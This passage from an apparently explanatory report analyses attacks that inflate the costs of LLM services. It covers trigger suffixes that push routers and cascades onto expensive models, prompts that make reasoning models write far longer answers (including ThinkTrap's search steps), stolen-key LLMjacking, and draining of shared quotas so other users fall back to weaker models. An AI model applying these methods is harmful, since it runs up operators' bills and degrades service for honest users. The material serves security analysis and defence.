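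The attack can also work when the strong model comes from a different family, because deferral depends only on the weak model's confidence. Accuracy is then less certain to improve. With Qwen as the weak model and Gemma as the strong one, accuracy on ScienceQA was 0.876 under attack, slightly below the 0.884 that Liu and colleagues list for the cascade without an attack.

### What the attacker needs

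Training the border requires access to the weak model's internals. An attacker has that access if the operator uses an open-weight model, but not if it uses a closed one such as Haiku 5.5. Liu and colleagues suggest training on a related model instead, but in all their experiments they trained the border on the weak model they attacked. They showed that a border trained on MMBench pictures works almost as well on the other two benchmarks, so the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of pictures the service usually receives. Simple image processing didn't reliably stop the attack, as a later section explains.

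The tests also covered only multiple-choice questions, where the response gave the answer letter on the first line and a brief explanation below it. A single token determines the answer in that format, and answer probability, the measure that fell most, is calculated from that token alone. How well a border would work on long, open-ended answers is unknown.

### Attacks on text-only cascades

Many cascades handle only text. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked a common design in which a separate small language model, the decision module, reads the question and the weak model's answer and decides whether to pass the query on. Their trigger is a short suffix that alternates between two kinds of piece. One kind makes the weak model answer wrongly, and the other makes the decision module pass the query on, preferably while leaving the weak model's answer wrong. They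 built the suffix with full access to both models.

The results below are for a cascade from Qwen2.5-3B to Phi-3.5-MoE, with the attack set to make the cascade pass on as many queries as possible. Cost is in tokens, weighted by price and model size.

| Task | Passed on, no attack | With random suffix | With optimised suffix | Rise in cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 42% | 77.5% | 91% | 2.5-fold | 84% → 66% |
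| Writing a sentence from given words | 37% | 50.5% | 88% | 2.4-fold | 93% → 85% |
| Sorting news by topic | 48% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 1.6-fold | 91.5% → 75.5% |
| Arithmetic problems | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87% | 1.6-fold | 75% → 69% |

A random suffix produces much of the effect, as it did with some routers. On the news task, the cascade passed on only three percentage points more of the queries with an optimised suffix than with random tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about the system could therefore do considerable damage to a cascade like this one.

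This suffix would be of little use to a customer who wants good answers. On the reading task, the strong model alone answers 86.5% of unaltered questions correctly. With the suffix, the cascade passed 91% of queries to the strong model. If the suffix had not affected the strong model's answers, the cascade would have scored at least 77.5%, even if every other answer was wrong. It scored 66%, so the suffix must also have made the strong model's answers worse.

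It is not yet known whether such suffixes raise costs on commercial models. Sun and colleagues tested suffixes on cascades of commercial models, including one from Grok 3 mini to Claude Opus 4.5. But they used a setting designed to keep wrong answers at the weak model, and the cascades' costs fell by 10% to 45%.

Some cascades ask a model to state its confidence as a number, which an attacker can influence without access to the model's internals. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% with typos, synonyms and reusable trigger words, mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They put the reusable triggers in the system prompt, which the operator normally writes, so an ordinary user might not be able to use that version of the attack. They also didn't test a cascade. Whether a drop of that size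 would send a query to the strong model depends on how far the original stated confidence was above the threshold.

### What deferral costs

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, express a cascade's average cost per query in units of the weak model's cost:

cost = 1 + r × f,

where r is again the price ratio and f the share of queries that go to the strong model. The 1 stands for the weak model's answer, which the operator always pays for.

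If the strong model costs 10 times as much per query as the weak one, and the operator plans to pass 10% of queries to it, the average query costs 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 units, where one unit is the price of a weak-model answer. If an attack makes the cascade pass every query to the strong model, the average rises to 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 units, or 5.5 times as much. Sending every query directly to the strong model would cost 10 units. The cascade costs more under this attack because the operator also pays for weak answers that it throws away.

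If f₀ is the planned share, a fully successful attack multiplies the cost by

(1 + r) / (1 + r × f₀).

This is always less than 1/f₀. A cascade that normally passes on 10% of its queries can't become more than ten times as expensive through deferral alone, however large the price ratio. Costs can rise most for the cascades that save the most in normal use, which have a high price ratio and a small planned share.

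The confidence measure can add to the cost. If it needs k separate answers from the weak model, as the agreement measure does, the cost becomes k + r × f. With five answers and a price ratio of 10, the planned cost at a 10% share is 6 units, and an attack raises it to 15. The increase is smaller in relative terms only because the cascade was already expensive to run. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that such a cascade saves money only if

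r > k / (1 − f).

With ten answers per query, the cascade saves money only if the strong model costs more than 11 times as much as the weak one, even when only 10% of queries reach the strong model. As an attack pushes this fraction, f, towards 1, the required price ratio grows without limit, and if every query reaches the strong model, the cascade can't save money at any ratio.

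## What the attack adds to the operator's bill

A successful trigger changes the share of queries that the strong model answers. Call that share b before the attack and a afterwards, and suppose that a strong call costs r times as much as a weak one. If a weak call costs one unit, the average query costs 1 + (r − 1) × b units before the attack and 1 + (r − 1) × a units afterwards. The attack therefore multiplies the cost by

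(1 + (r − 1) × a) / (1 + (r − 1) × b).

A Fable 5.2 query costs 80 times as much as a Haiku 5.5 query. If a router normally sends 5% of queries to Fable, a trigger that upgrades 90% of the others raises Fable's share to 90.5%. Counting a Haiku query as one unit, the average cost per query rises from 4.95 units to 72.5, nearly 15 times as much. With GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose prices differ only fourfold, the same trigger would raise the average cost about 3.2-fold.

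### The saving sets the limit

The worst case for the operator is that every query goes to the strong model, so that a = 1. The cost then rises by a factor of r / (1 + (r − 1) × b). This is equivalent to the formula for the saving from routing, because both compare a routed service with one that always uses the strong model. An attack can therefore multiply the cost by at most the factor by which routing had divided it. For example, an attack can raise costs up to sixteenfold if routing had cut them sixteenfold, but only by half if routing had cut them by a third.

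This holds even when queries differ in length. In the extreme case from Elbakoury and colleagues, long, hard queries shrank the saving from 17-fold to 1.5-fold, and the most that rerouting could raise the bill shrinks equally. The limit leaves out the price of the trigger's own tokens, but ten extra tokens add only 0.4% to the cost of a typical query on Fable 5.2. It also leaves out any change the trigger causes in the length of the answer, which can affect the bill much more.

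The cost factor is also always less than a / b, whatever the two models cost, so we can limit the rise in cost even when a study reports only how many queries moved. In the test on NotDiamond by Shafran and colleagues, GPT-4o's share rose from 82% to at most 85%, so the cost can't have risen by more than about 4%. With o1-mini as the strong model, the triggers also moved 3% to 6% of its queries to the weak model, and the cost rose by at most about 11%.

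### Measured increases

Researchers have published few direct measurements of cost, all on commercial routers and all on small sets of questions.

| Router and questions | Strong share | Measured rise in cost | Limit from a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify, 2024, open-ended | 49% → 93% | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| OpenRouter, 2024, open-ended, working triggers only | 4% → 100% | more than 8-fold | 25-fold |
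| OpenRouter, R2A, multiple-choice | 12% → 89% | 2.7-fold per token | 7.4-fold |
| OpenRouter, R2A, RouterArena | 25% → 93% | 2.9-fold per token | 3.7-fold |

The first two rows come from Shafran and colleagues, who used the same 72 questions on both routers. On Unify, the questions cost $0.13 without triggers and between $0.21 and $0.23 with them. On OpenRouter, triggers raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25.

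The two results can be checked against each other because GPT-4o was the expensive model in both. On OpenRouter, having GPT-4o answer all 72 questions cost $0.25. If GPT-4o also accounts for nearly all of the cost on Unify, answering 49% of the questions with it should cost about $0.12, and answering 93% about $0.23. Both figures are close to what Shafran and colleagues measured.

The triggers worked well on both routers, but the cost rose five times as much on OpenRouter in relative terms, mainly because OpenRouter sent far fewer questions to GPT-4o before the attack. It sent only three of the 72 and was saving its customer nearly 90%. Unify already sent half the questions to GPT-4o, so an attack could at most double the cost.

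The eightfold rise applies only to the nine triggers out of 40 that had any effect on OpenRouter. The average cost over all 40 would be about $0.08, or 2.7 times the normal amount. Eightfold is the better estimate for an attacker who can test the triggers first, since they would use one of the nine, and 2.7-fold is better for one who picks a trigger blindly.

Tang and colleagues report cost per million tokens from OpenRouter's billing data, and their two results fit the formula less well. A 2.9-fold rise on RouterArena corresponds to strong models that cost about ten times as much as weak ones, but the 2.7-fold rise on the multiple-choice questions corresponds to a ratio of only four. OpenRouter chose among many models at many prices, so no single ratio describes it. The share of multiple-choice questions that normally went to strong models also varied widely, averaging 12% with a standard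 deviation of 17 points over three runs. If that share was about 26% when they measured the cost, a tenfold price ratio would fit both results.

The cost of a query also depends on how many tokens it uses. On RouterArena, the average answer grew from 356 tokens to 740 under attack. The questions stayed almost the same length, so total tokens per query rose by a factor of between 1 and 2.1, and the cost per query by a factor of between 2.9 and 6. On short factual questions, the answers became half as long, which would have offset part of the higher price per token.

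### From the attacked queries to the whole bill

These factors apply to the queries that carry a trigger. An operator pays for everyone's queries, and most of them are normally honest.

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 queries a day, and its router sends 20% of them to the strong model. A strong call costs 2 cents and a weak one 0.1 cent, so the daily bill is $400 for strong calls and $80 for weak ones, or $480 in all. If a middleman adds a trigger to one query in ten, and the trigger always sends the query to the strong model, those 10,000 queries cost $200 instead of $48, a little over four times as much. The whole bill rises 32%, to $632.

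In general, if a share p of the queries carries the trigger and the attack multiplies their cost by F, the bill grows by a factor of

1 + p × (F − 1).

To double this operator's bill, the attacker would have to alter nearly a third of all the queries. The same attack has very different effects on routers with other settings:

| Normal strong share | Daily bill | With a tenth of queries forced upward | Rise | Rise if all queries are forced upward |
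|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $195 | $375.50 | 93% | 10.3-fold |
| 20% | $480 | $632 | 32% | 4.2-fold |
| 50% | $1,050 | $1,145 | 9% | 1.9-fold |
| 80% | $1,620 | $1,658 | 2% | 1.2-fold |

The most economical router has by far the largest relative increase in cost. In dollars, the increases in the first two rows differ little ($180.50 and $152), because each upgraded query adds the same 1.9 cents whichever router is attacked. The operator of the most economical router still has the lowest bill after the attack, but that bill exceeds its planned budget.

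In the second row, the strong model's share of all queries rises from 20% to 28%, which an operator could mistake for an ordinary change in what users ask. But the extra $152 a day adds up to about $55,000 a year.

The sums change if the attacker sends new queries instead of altering existing ones. Ten thousand additional easy questions would add $10 to the bill if the weak model answered them all. With a working trigger, they add $200. The trigger accounts for $190 of that, since anyone could add the other $10 by sending the same questions without it.

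### What the attacker spends and gains

Making a trigger is cheap. The 120 queries that R2A needs to learn how a router directs queries cost Tang and colleagues $0.98, or about 0.8 cents each. The attacker also needs a graphics processor for hours, or for minutes with the older hill-climbing search. In the example above, the operator's extra cost passes $0.98 after 52 upgraded queries.

The attacker's running costs depend on how the queries get into the service. A middleman pays nothing per query, because the users have already paid. Someone with a free account or a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra up to the account's limit. A saboteur may instead pay for each query. If a query is priced at half a cent and costs the operator 2.08 cents to answer with Fable 5.2, the operator loses about $3.20 for each dollar the saboteur spends.

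For a customer engaged in arbitrage, that loss is the point of the exercise. The gain per query is Y − X, the strong model's price less the application's charge. Over n queries, after subtracting the cost C of making the trigger, the customer saves

n × (Y − X) − C.

With the same prices and C = $0.98, the customer is ahead after 63 queries.

This assumes that every query reaches the strong model. When the trigger fails, the customer pays half a cent for an answer from Haiku 5.5 that would have cost 0.026 cents directly. Compared with paying the supplier's list prices, the customer saves money once about 23% of their queries reach Fable 5.2. Normally only 5% do, which is too few to save money, but even a fairly poor trigger would raise the share above that threshold.

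The operator's margin on honest queries can absorb some of the added cost. The service stops covering its model costs only once arbitrage customers send about 19% of all queries. The operator could then raise its price, but honest customers would pay the higher price too.

Arbitrage fails where the customer pays for whichever model answers. OpenRouter bills that way, so a developer who puts triggers in their own queries to its router only raises their own bill. Arbitrage becomes possible for the users of an application that the developer builds on the router and sells at a fixed price. Even then, it fails if the fixed price is higher than the strong model's own price, or if the application is so specialised that nobody would want to use it as a general chatbot.

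### Would hard questions do just as well?

Someone who only wants to run up the bill could skip the trigger and ask questions that the router would send to the strong model anyway. Shafran and colleagues call an attack "unconstrained" if the attacker may send anything, and "input adaptation" if the attacker has to change where given queries go without changing what they ask. All their experiments concern input adaptation. They reason correctly that a method for it also works for unconstrained attacks, but that doesn't show that an unconstrained attacker needs the method.

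The results from Tang and colleagues allow a rough test. They measured how often eight routers chose a strong model on six sets of questions, with and without a suffix. A saboteur free to choose the questions would pick whichever set the router favours most:

| Router | Most favoured questions, no suffix | Strong share | Highest share on any set with R2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRouter | School mathematics | 100% | 100% |
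| RouterDC | Conversation | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | 99% | 100% |
| P2L | Conversation | 93% | 100% |
| Matrix factorisation | School mathematics | 85% | 100% |
| BERT | Conversation | 60% | 100% |
| OpenRouter | Difficult real-world requests | 57% | 93% |
| Similarity | Difficult real-world requests | 44% | 93% |

On the first four routers, adding a trigger suffix to questions gives this saboteur almost no advantage. Even grade-school arithmetic questions are enough to reach the strong model on two of them. On the last three, the suffix clearly raises the share of queries sent to the strong model.

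The operator's bill also depends on how long the answers are. OpenRouter sent only 57% of the difficult requests to a strong model, but answers to the difficult requests averaged 2,006 tokens, against 740 for RouterArena questions with the trigger suffix. If the strong and weak models write answers of similar length, a difficult request without the suffix cost at least 1.6 times as much as a RouterArena question with it, whatever the price ratio. Adding the suffix to the difficult requests made almost no difference. On the one commercial router in the table, a saboteur with their own account would therefore have raised the bill more by asking long, difficult questions than by using triggers.

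A trigger might still help against an application that accepts only a narrow range of queries, such as a shop's customer-service assistant, where a stream of difficult physics problems would stand out. It might also help against a router whose threshold is so high that ordinary hard questions may not reach it. Nobody has published a test of either case.

The objection is much weaker when the attacker can't choose the questions. An arbitrage customer needs answers to their own questions, and a middleman has to pass on the user's. Without the trigger, the router would send many of these questions to the weak model. Any of those that reach the strong model instead do so because of the trigger, so the upgrade rate is a fair measure of what the trigger adds for these two attackers.

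### Denial of wallet before language models

Attackers ran up other people's computing bills long before services routed queries between language models. According to The Daily Swig's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources*, the idea goes back to a 2008 blog post that called it "economic denial of sustainability". The name "denial of wallet" may have first appeared on Twitter in 2013. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett's *Denial of Wallet Preemptive Defence* lists click fraud, in which advertisers pay for worthless clicks, as one of the attack's earlier forms.

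*Denial of Wallet* (2021) applies the term to serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs an application's code on request and adds capacity automatically. A serverless application therefore keeps running under a flood of requests that would put an ordinary server out of action, and the application's owner pays for every request.

That kind of attack increases the number of requests, while the price per request stays roughly fixed. A routing attack raises the price per request and can leave the number of requests unchanged, so an operator who monitors only that number will miss it. Someone who steals an API key for a model supplier's service can raise both, because the thief chooses which model to call and how often.

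### Recorded losses

The large losses on record come from stolen access, which the security company Sysdig named "LLMjacking" in 2024. Its best-known figure is a calculation, however. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described an attacker who had used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, and worked out what such an attacker could cost the victim at most. The supplier's quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. With four regions in use around the clock, that makes

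500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

Sysdig itself described this in 2026 as a modelled worst case. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) also estimates a cost of over $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig did observe more than 85,000 requests over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on one day in July 2024.

Actual charges have since reached the same scale. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, reports fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses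 Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports bills of up to $1 million.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has described how attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. They used it for three weeks and consumed model credits worth $600,000, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. That is nearly $29,000 a day. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, so the $600,000 is the value of the credits used, not a loss to METR.

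Some attackers don't need to steal a key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, requires no password by default, and Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy servers that imitated such open systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. They traced some of the sessions to a group that resold the access. The number of sessions indicates demand for free model access, but it can't be converted into a loss. The owner of an open Ollama server loses processing capacity and electricity, but no supplier charges them by the token.

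Routing attacks would be unlikely to match the larger of these sums. At 1.9 cents per upgraded query, adding $100,000 a day would take more than five million upgraded queries. The service in the example gets only 100,000 queries a day, so rerouting its existing traffic could add at most $1,520 a day to its bill. A thief with a working key doesn't need a router or a trigger, and can keep making calls until someone notices or a limit stops them.

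There appears to be no public record of a routing attack raising an operator's bill outside research. Researchers tested attacks on Unify, OpenRouter and ChatGPT, which are live commercial services, but they used their own accounts and paid for the tests themselves. In the one case from outside research that Zhang and colleagues cite, the attacker got the GPT-5 router to send queries to a cheaper model. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Unlike a stolen key, which leaves a bill that nobody in the company can explain, a routing attack is hard to notice because its calls look ordinary and come from ordinary accounts.

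## How longer answers multiply the cost

An attacker can raise the price of each token by moving a query to the strong model. The other way to raise the bill is to make the model write more tokens. For a query of n_in tokens and an answer of n_out tokens, the operator pays

p_in × n_in + p_out × n_out,

where p_in and p_out are the supplier's prices for input and output. The steps a reasoning model writes on the way to its answer count as output, even if the user never sees them.

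### How prompts keep a model writing

A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. Miao, Cao and colleagues analyse the effect of this in *Chatter Attack*. If the chance of stopping is q at every step and the service cuts answers off after B tokens, the average length is

(1 − (1 − q)^B) / q.

If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping at each token and a limit of 16,384 tokens, its answers average 1,000 tokens. If the chance is one in 10,000, they average about 8,060. In practice the chance changes from token to token, and the attacker tries to keep it low for as long as possible.

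*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that lengthen a model's answers and sorts them by the kind of text they produce. In "overthinking", the model stays on task and can still stop normally, but it writes far more than the task needs. In "unbounded drift", the model loses track of the task or fails to stop, and often repeats itself.

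*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes reasoning models overthink. The attacker trains a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that take a long time to work through. To measure each puzzle's effect, a small program predicts the length of the answer from the internal state of an open-weight model that has just read the puzzle. The prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas running a reasoning model on each puzzle would get slower as the puzzles improved. The attacker then sends the finished puzzles to other models, without needing inside knowledge of them.

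ThinkTrap also works without inside knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, search for a 20-token prompt using only the length of the target's answers:

1. Start with a list of 20 numbers, and use a fixed random matrix to turn it into 20 points in the space where language models represent tokens.
2. Replace each point with the nearest real token, taken from an open model's vocabulary.
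3. Send the resulting prompt to the target and count the tokens in the answer.
4. Shift the numbers towards those that gave the longest answers, and repeat.

The survey classifies ThinkTrap as overthinking. This classification is debatable because a prompt made this way doesn't have to contain a task for the model to stay on.

The Chatter attack adds a 20-token prefix to the user's unchanged question. The search favours prefixes that make the model open with a short expression of doubt, return its attention to that opening whenever it writes a word such as "wait" or "however", and remain uncertain about what to write next. One version needs full access to the model. Another doesn't need gradients but still uses the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The attack is designed to cause overthinking, but the result can look more like drifting off topic. In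 one published example, the model ignores a simple question about an hourly wage and tries to decode the meaningless prefix.

### How much longer the answers become

Miao and colleagues tested the Chatter attack on three open-weight models and three online services. These are the average answer lengths on grade-school mathematics problems, in tokens:

| Model | Attacker's access | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
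|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Full | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| The same model | No gradients | 424 | 7,847 | 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Full | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No gradients | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prefix made on gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prefix made on the 7B model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |

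The largest factor comes from the smallest model, on easy questions with short normal answers. A smaller factor can cost the operator more money when the normal answers are long. On three harder sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote only 2.6 to 3.2 times as much as usual, but the attack added between 3,800 and 9,300 tokens per answer, compared with 2,600 on the school problems.

The attack often prevents a correct answer. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because it reached the 16,384-token limit before giving a final answer. The attack is therefore useful mainly to someone who wants to sabotage the service. The exception is o3, whose accuracy changed by less than three percentage points but whose answers were only about two to three times as long.

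ReasoningBomb produced longer answers on stronger models. Its most effective version drew answers averaging 18,759 tokens across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe this as six to seven times the length of answers to ordinary queries, but they appear to have averaged across two very different sets of questions. ReasoningBomb's answers were 16 times as long as answers to short factual questions, 4.4 times as long as answers to a set of reasoning questions, and 1.6 times as long as answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. As with routing, a saboteur can get much of the effect just by asking hard questions.

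The paper also reports a ratio of 287 between the length of the answer and the length of the prompt. Any short question with a long answer has a high ratio, so this figure doesn't mean that the attack makes a query 287 times as expensive.

ThinkTrap reports no comparable factor. Li and colleagues tested the attack on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and measured answer length as a share of a 4,096-token limit. The attack could push answers to that limit after a search that used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and cost well under a dollar. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, say ThinkTrap uses 50 to 100 times as many tokens as standard requests, but the ThinkTrap paper gives no such figure, and the hundredfold increase it reports is in response time.

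The prompts also transferred poorly. Those made for one small model usually produced answers of fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, though they often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. In a routed service, a prompt tuned to the weak model may therefore do little to lengthen the strong model's answer.

### Price times length

Suppose that the weak model costs $2.50 per million output tokens, the strong model costs $25, and a normal answer has 400 tokens. The cost of the answer is then:

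| | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Strong model | 1 cent | 5 cents |

Moving the query to the strong model multiplies the cost of the answer by ten, and making the answer five times as long multiplies it by five, so doing both multiplies it by fifty. Rerouting alone adds 0.9 cents and lengthening alone adds 0.4 cents, but doing both adds 4.9 cents, because the operator pays the strong model's higher price for every extra token.

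*Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million output tokens and Qwen3.5-Plus at $2.40, about a tenfold difference. If a query with a 600-token question moves from Qwen to Claude and gets a longer answer, its total cost rises from 0.12 cents to 5.3 cents, about 44-fold. The factor is below fifty because the question doesn't get longer.

The fiftyfold rise applies only to a query that would have gone to the weak model. If a router with this tenfold price ratio normally sends 20% of queries to the strong model, its average answer costs 2.8 times as much as a weak one. An attack that sends every query to the strong model and makes every answer five times as long raises the average to 50 times the cost of a normal weak answer, about 18 times the router's normal average.

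That is also five times what the operator would pay for normal answers with no router. Rerouting alone can't raise costs above the no-router level, because it can only cancel the savings from routing. Lengthening answers has no such limit, and it works just as well on a service that uses a single model.

No published study appears to have measured routing attacks and answer-lengthening attacks together on a language-model router. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues measured cost attacks by the share of queries that changed models, but did not account for the length of the answers. The ThinkTrap experiments sent queries through OpenRouter but tested each model separately. Tang and colleagues' attack on OpenRouter's automatic router also changed the length of answers, but their suffix was designed only to change the choice of model.

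The nearest test is on image-processing systems. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic-monitoring system in which a detector passes people to one model and cars to another that needs 32 times as much computation per object. They altered images so that the detector reported many objects that weren't there. Total computation rose 41-fold when the attack targeted the path for people and 1,254-fold when it targeted the path for cars. The second figure is about 31 times the first, close to the 32-fold difference between the models, so the number of calls and the computation per call multiplied almost exactly.

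On a language-model service, the two factors may not be independent. A prefix that lengthens the weak model's answers may not work on the strong one, and adding a second string to the query could weaken the trigger. However, a single prompt might both reach the strong model and lengthen its answer. Routers tend to score meaningless text as hard, and the Chatter prefix is meaningless. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are hard questions, which a router is supposed to send to the strong model. The fiftyfold figure comes from simply multiplying the two factors, so a real attack might fall well short of it.

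### What limits the product

An output cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. As Gu and colleagues point out, an attack can lengthen an answer by at most the ratio of the cap to the normal length. If r is the price ratio between the models, B the cap and L the normal length, the most that the cost of an answer can rise is

r × B / L.

If answers normally run to 400 tokens and the strong model costs ten times as much per token as the weak one, capping answers at 2,000 tokens still lets an attacker raise the cost of an answer fiftyfold, while a cap of 1,000 limits the increase to twenty-fivefold. At $25 per million tokens, an answer capped at 1,000 tokens can cost no more than 2.5 cents, whatever the attacker sends.

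B is hard to choose because the cap has to leave room for the longest answers that honest users need, which may be many times the average length. *Chatter Attack* includes a test with a cap of 8,192 tokens, which would still let a 424-token answer grow 19-fold. A tighter cap cuts off more legitimate answers, and the operator still pays for the part the model has written. It most affects answers to hard questions, which are the ones that routing reserves for the strong model.

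A reasoning budget limits the text that a model writes before its answer. It works if the software counts the tokens and stops the reasoning when the budget is used up. The answer needs its own limit, or an attacker can lengthen the answer instead.

Many settings that look like budgets don't cap the length of an answer. Some models offer levels of reasoning effort, such as the low, medium and high settings of gpt-oss-20b that *HRBench* (2026) describes, but these only change how much the model tends to write. Asking the model to be brief is an even weaker control. Miao and colleagues tried two prompts that told the 7B model to be concise. The prompts cut the average answer under attack from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and 5,088, but even the shorter average was 12 times the normal length.

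A model's context limit, the total amount of text it can handle at once, limits how long an answer can be, but it is often very high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can handle a million tokens, so if that were the only limit, a 400-token answer could grow to about 2,500 times its length.

All these limits apply to a single call. An application that makes several calls to answer one query can stay under the cap on each call and still use many tokens in total, so Gu and colleagues argue that the operator also has to count tokens across the whole chain of calls.

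### Who pays for the extra tokens

An operator that buys tokens from a supplier and charges users a flat fee per query bears the whole increase. If it charged half a cent, it would lose 4.8 cents on the 5.3-cent query above. If the operator passes on the supplier's charges instead, the user who sent the query pays for the long answer, whether that user is a saboteur or a middleman's victim.

When a company runs its own model and sells access by subscription, as with ChatGPT Plus, longer answers use more of its processors' time and electricity while the subscriber's fee stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated a service in which one query in ten was an attack and no answer could exceed about 32,000 tokens. The attack queries took 64.3% of the computing time, about 16 times as much per query as ordinary ones. The service therefore needed two and a half times as much computing as it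 would have for the same number of ordinary queries.

Li and colleagues note that some companies offer free access to open-weight models to attract users, so they bear such costs without collecting a fee.

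## How a shared quota runs out and other users get the weaker model

An operator can stop rerouting and long answers from running up an unlimited bill by capping what the service spends on the strong model. If all users draw on the same cap, an attacker's queries compete with everyone else's for a limited number of strong-model calls, and other users bear much of the loss. It takes four steps:

1. The operator sets a shared quota, such as a number of strong-model calls per day.
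2. The attacker sends easy queries with a trigger that makes them look hard, and each one that reaches the strong model uses up a call.
3. The quota runs out earlier than the operator expected.
4. The fallback sends every later query to the weak model, however high it scores, until the quota resets.

The attacker can stop once the quota is gone, because the fallback stays in force until the reset.

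### How many queries fall back

Suppose ordinary users send 1,000 queries a day, 500 of them need the strong model, and the operator allows 600 strong calls a day. On a normal day the quota never runs out. An attacker then adds 300 easy queries containing a trigger that always makes the router select the strong model. The router now selects the strong model 800 times, so 200 queries go to the weaker model instead. How many of those come from ordinary users depends on when the attacker's queries arrive.

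If the attacker's queries are spread evenly among the ordinary ones, three quarters of each kind reach the strong model and 125 ordinary queries fall back to the weaker one. With steady traffic from midnight to midnight, the quota lasts until 6 p.m. If the attacker sends all 300 queries just after midnight, they take half the quota, and 200 ordinary queries fall back, starting at about 2:24 p.m. An attacker who waits until the end of the day harms no other user, because all 500 ordinary queries have already reached the strong model.

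In general, let H be the number of ordinary queries that need the strong model, A the number of forced queries and K the quota. If H + A is greater than K, the number of ordinary queries that fall back is

- H × (1 − K / (H + A)) if the two groups are evenly mixed;
- H + A − K, up to a maximum of H, if the attacker goes first.

An attacker whose queries arrive first has to use up the spare capacity, K − H, before other users lose any calls to the strong model. After that, each forced query displaces one ordinary query. In the example, the spare capacity is 100 calls, and 600 forced queries would leave ordinary users with no calls to the strong model. An operator who limits spending by setting the quota close to normal use gives other users less protection.

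A less reliable trigger does less damage. Shafran and colleagues found an average upgrade rate of 70% for triggers transferred between routers. At that rate, 300 attempts send 210 queries to the strong model, which pushes 110 ordinary queries to the weaker model if the attacker's queries arrive first and about 78 if the two are mixed. The attacker could also skip the trigger and ask hard questions, which use up the quota just as well.

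Many quotas count dollars instead of calls, so an attacker can use them up faster by making answers longer. At Fable 5.2's prices, a $12.48 budget covers 600 typical queries at 2.08 cents each. If the attacker can also lengthen each answer from 400 tokens to 2,000, a query costs 8.48 cents, and 148 queries use up the budget.

The operator can't easily prevent this by checking the budget before each call, because a call's price depends on the length of the answer, which isn't known in advance. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for workloads without attackers in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*. In their model, the first call that brings spending to or over the limit ends service for all later tasks, so one unusually long answer can leave many later users without an answer.

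### Routers that adjust their own threshold

An operator can avoid a sudden cut-off by letting the router adjust its threshold during the day so that a fixed share of queries goes to the strong model. Suppose the share is 50%, and the router receives 1,000 ordinary queries and 300 from an attacker. It sends 650 queries to the strong model. If the attacker's queries score highest, all 300 are among them. That leaves room for only 350 of the 500 ordinary queries that need the strong model, so the other 150 go to the weak model.

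A fixed quota leaves users who arrive late in the day with the weaker model. If the service uses an adjustable threshold instead, the threshold rises until only the highest-scoring ordinary queries clear it, so people with moderately hard questions get the weaker model at any hour.

The attacker's queries have to outscore other users' queries, which is harder than clearing a fixed threshold. If they score about the same as ordinary hard queries, the two groups share the 650 calls in proportion to their numbers, and the attack displaces only about 94 ordinary queries. Judging by the score rises that Zhang and colleagues measured, queries with triggers could probably outscore almost any ordinary query on the matrix-factorisation router, but perhaps not on the similarity router.

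If the router holds the strong model's share at s, and ordinary users need exactly that share, A top-scoring queries displace

(1 − s) × A

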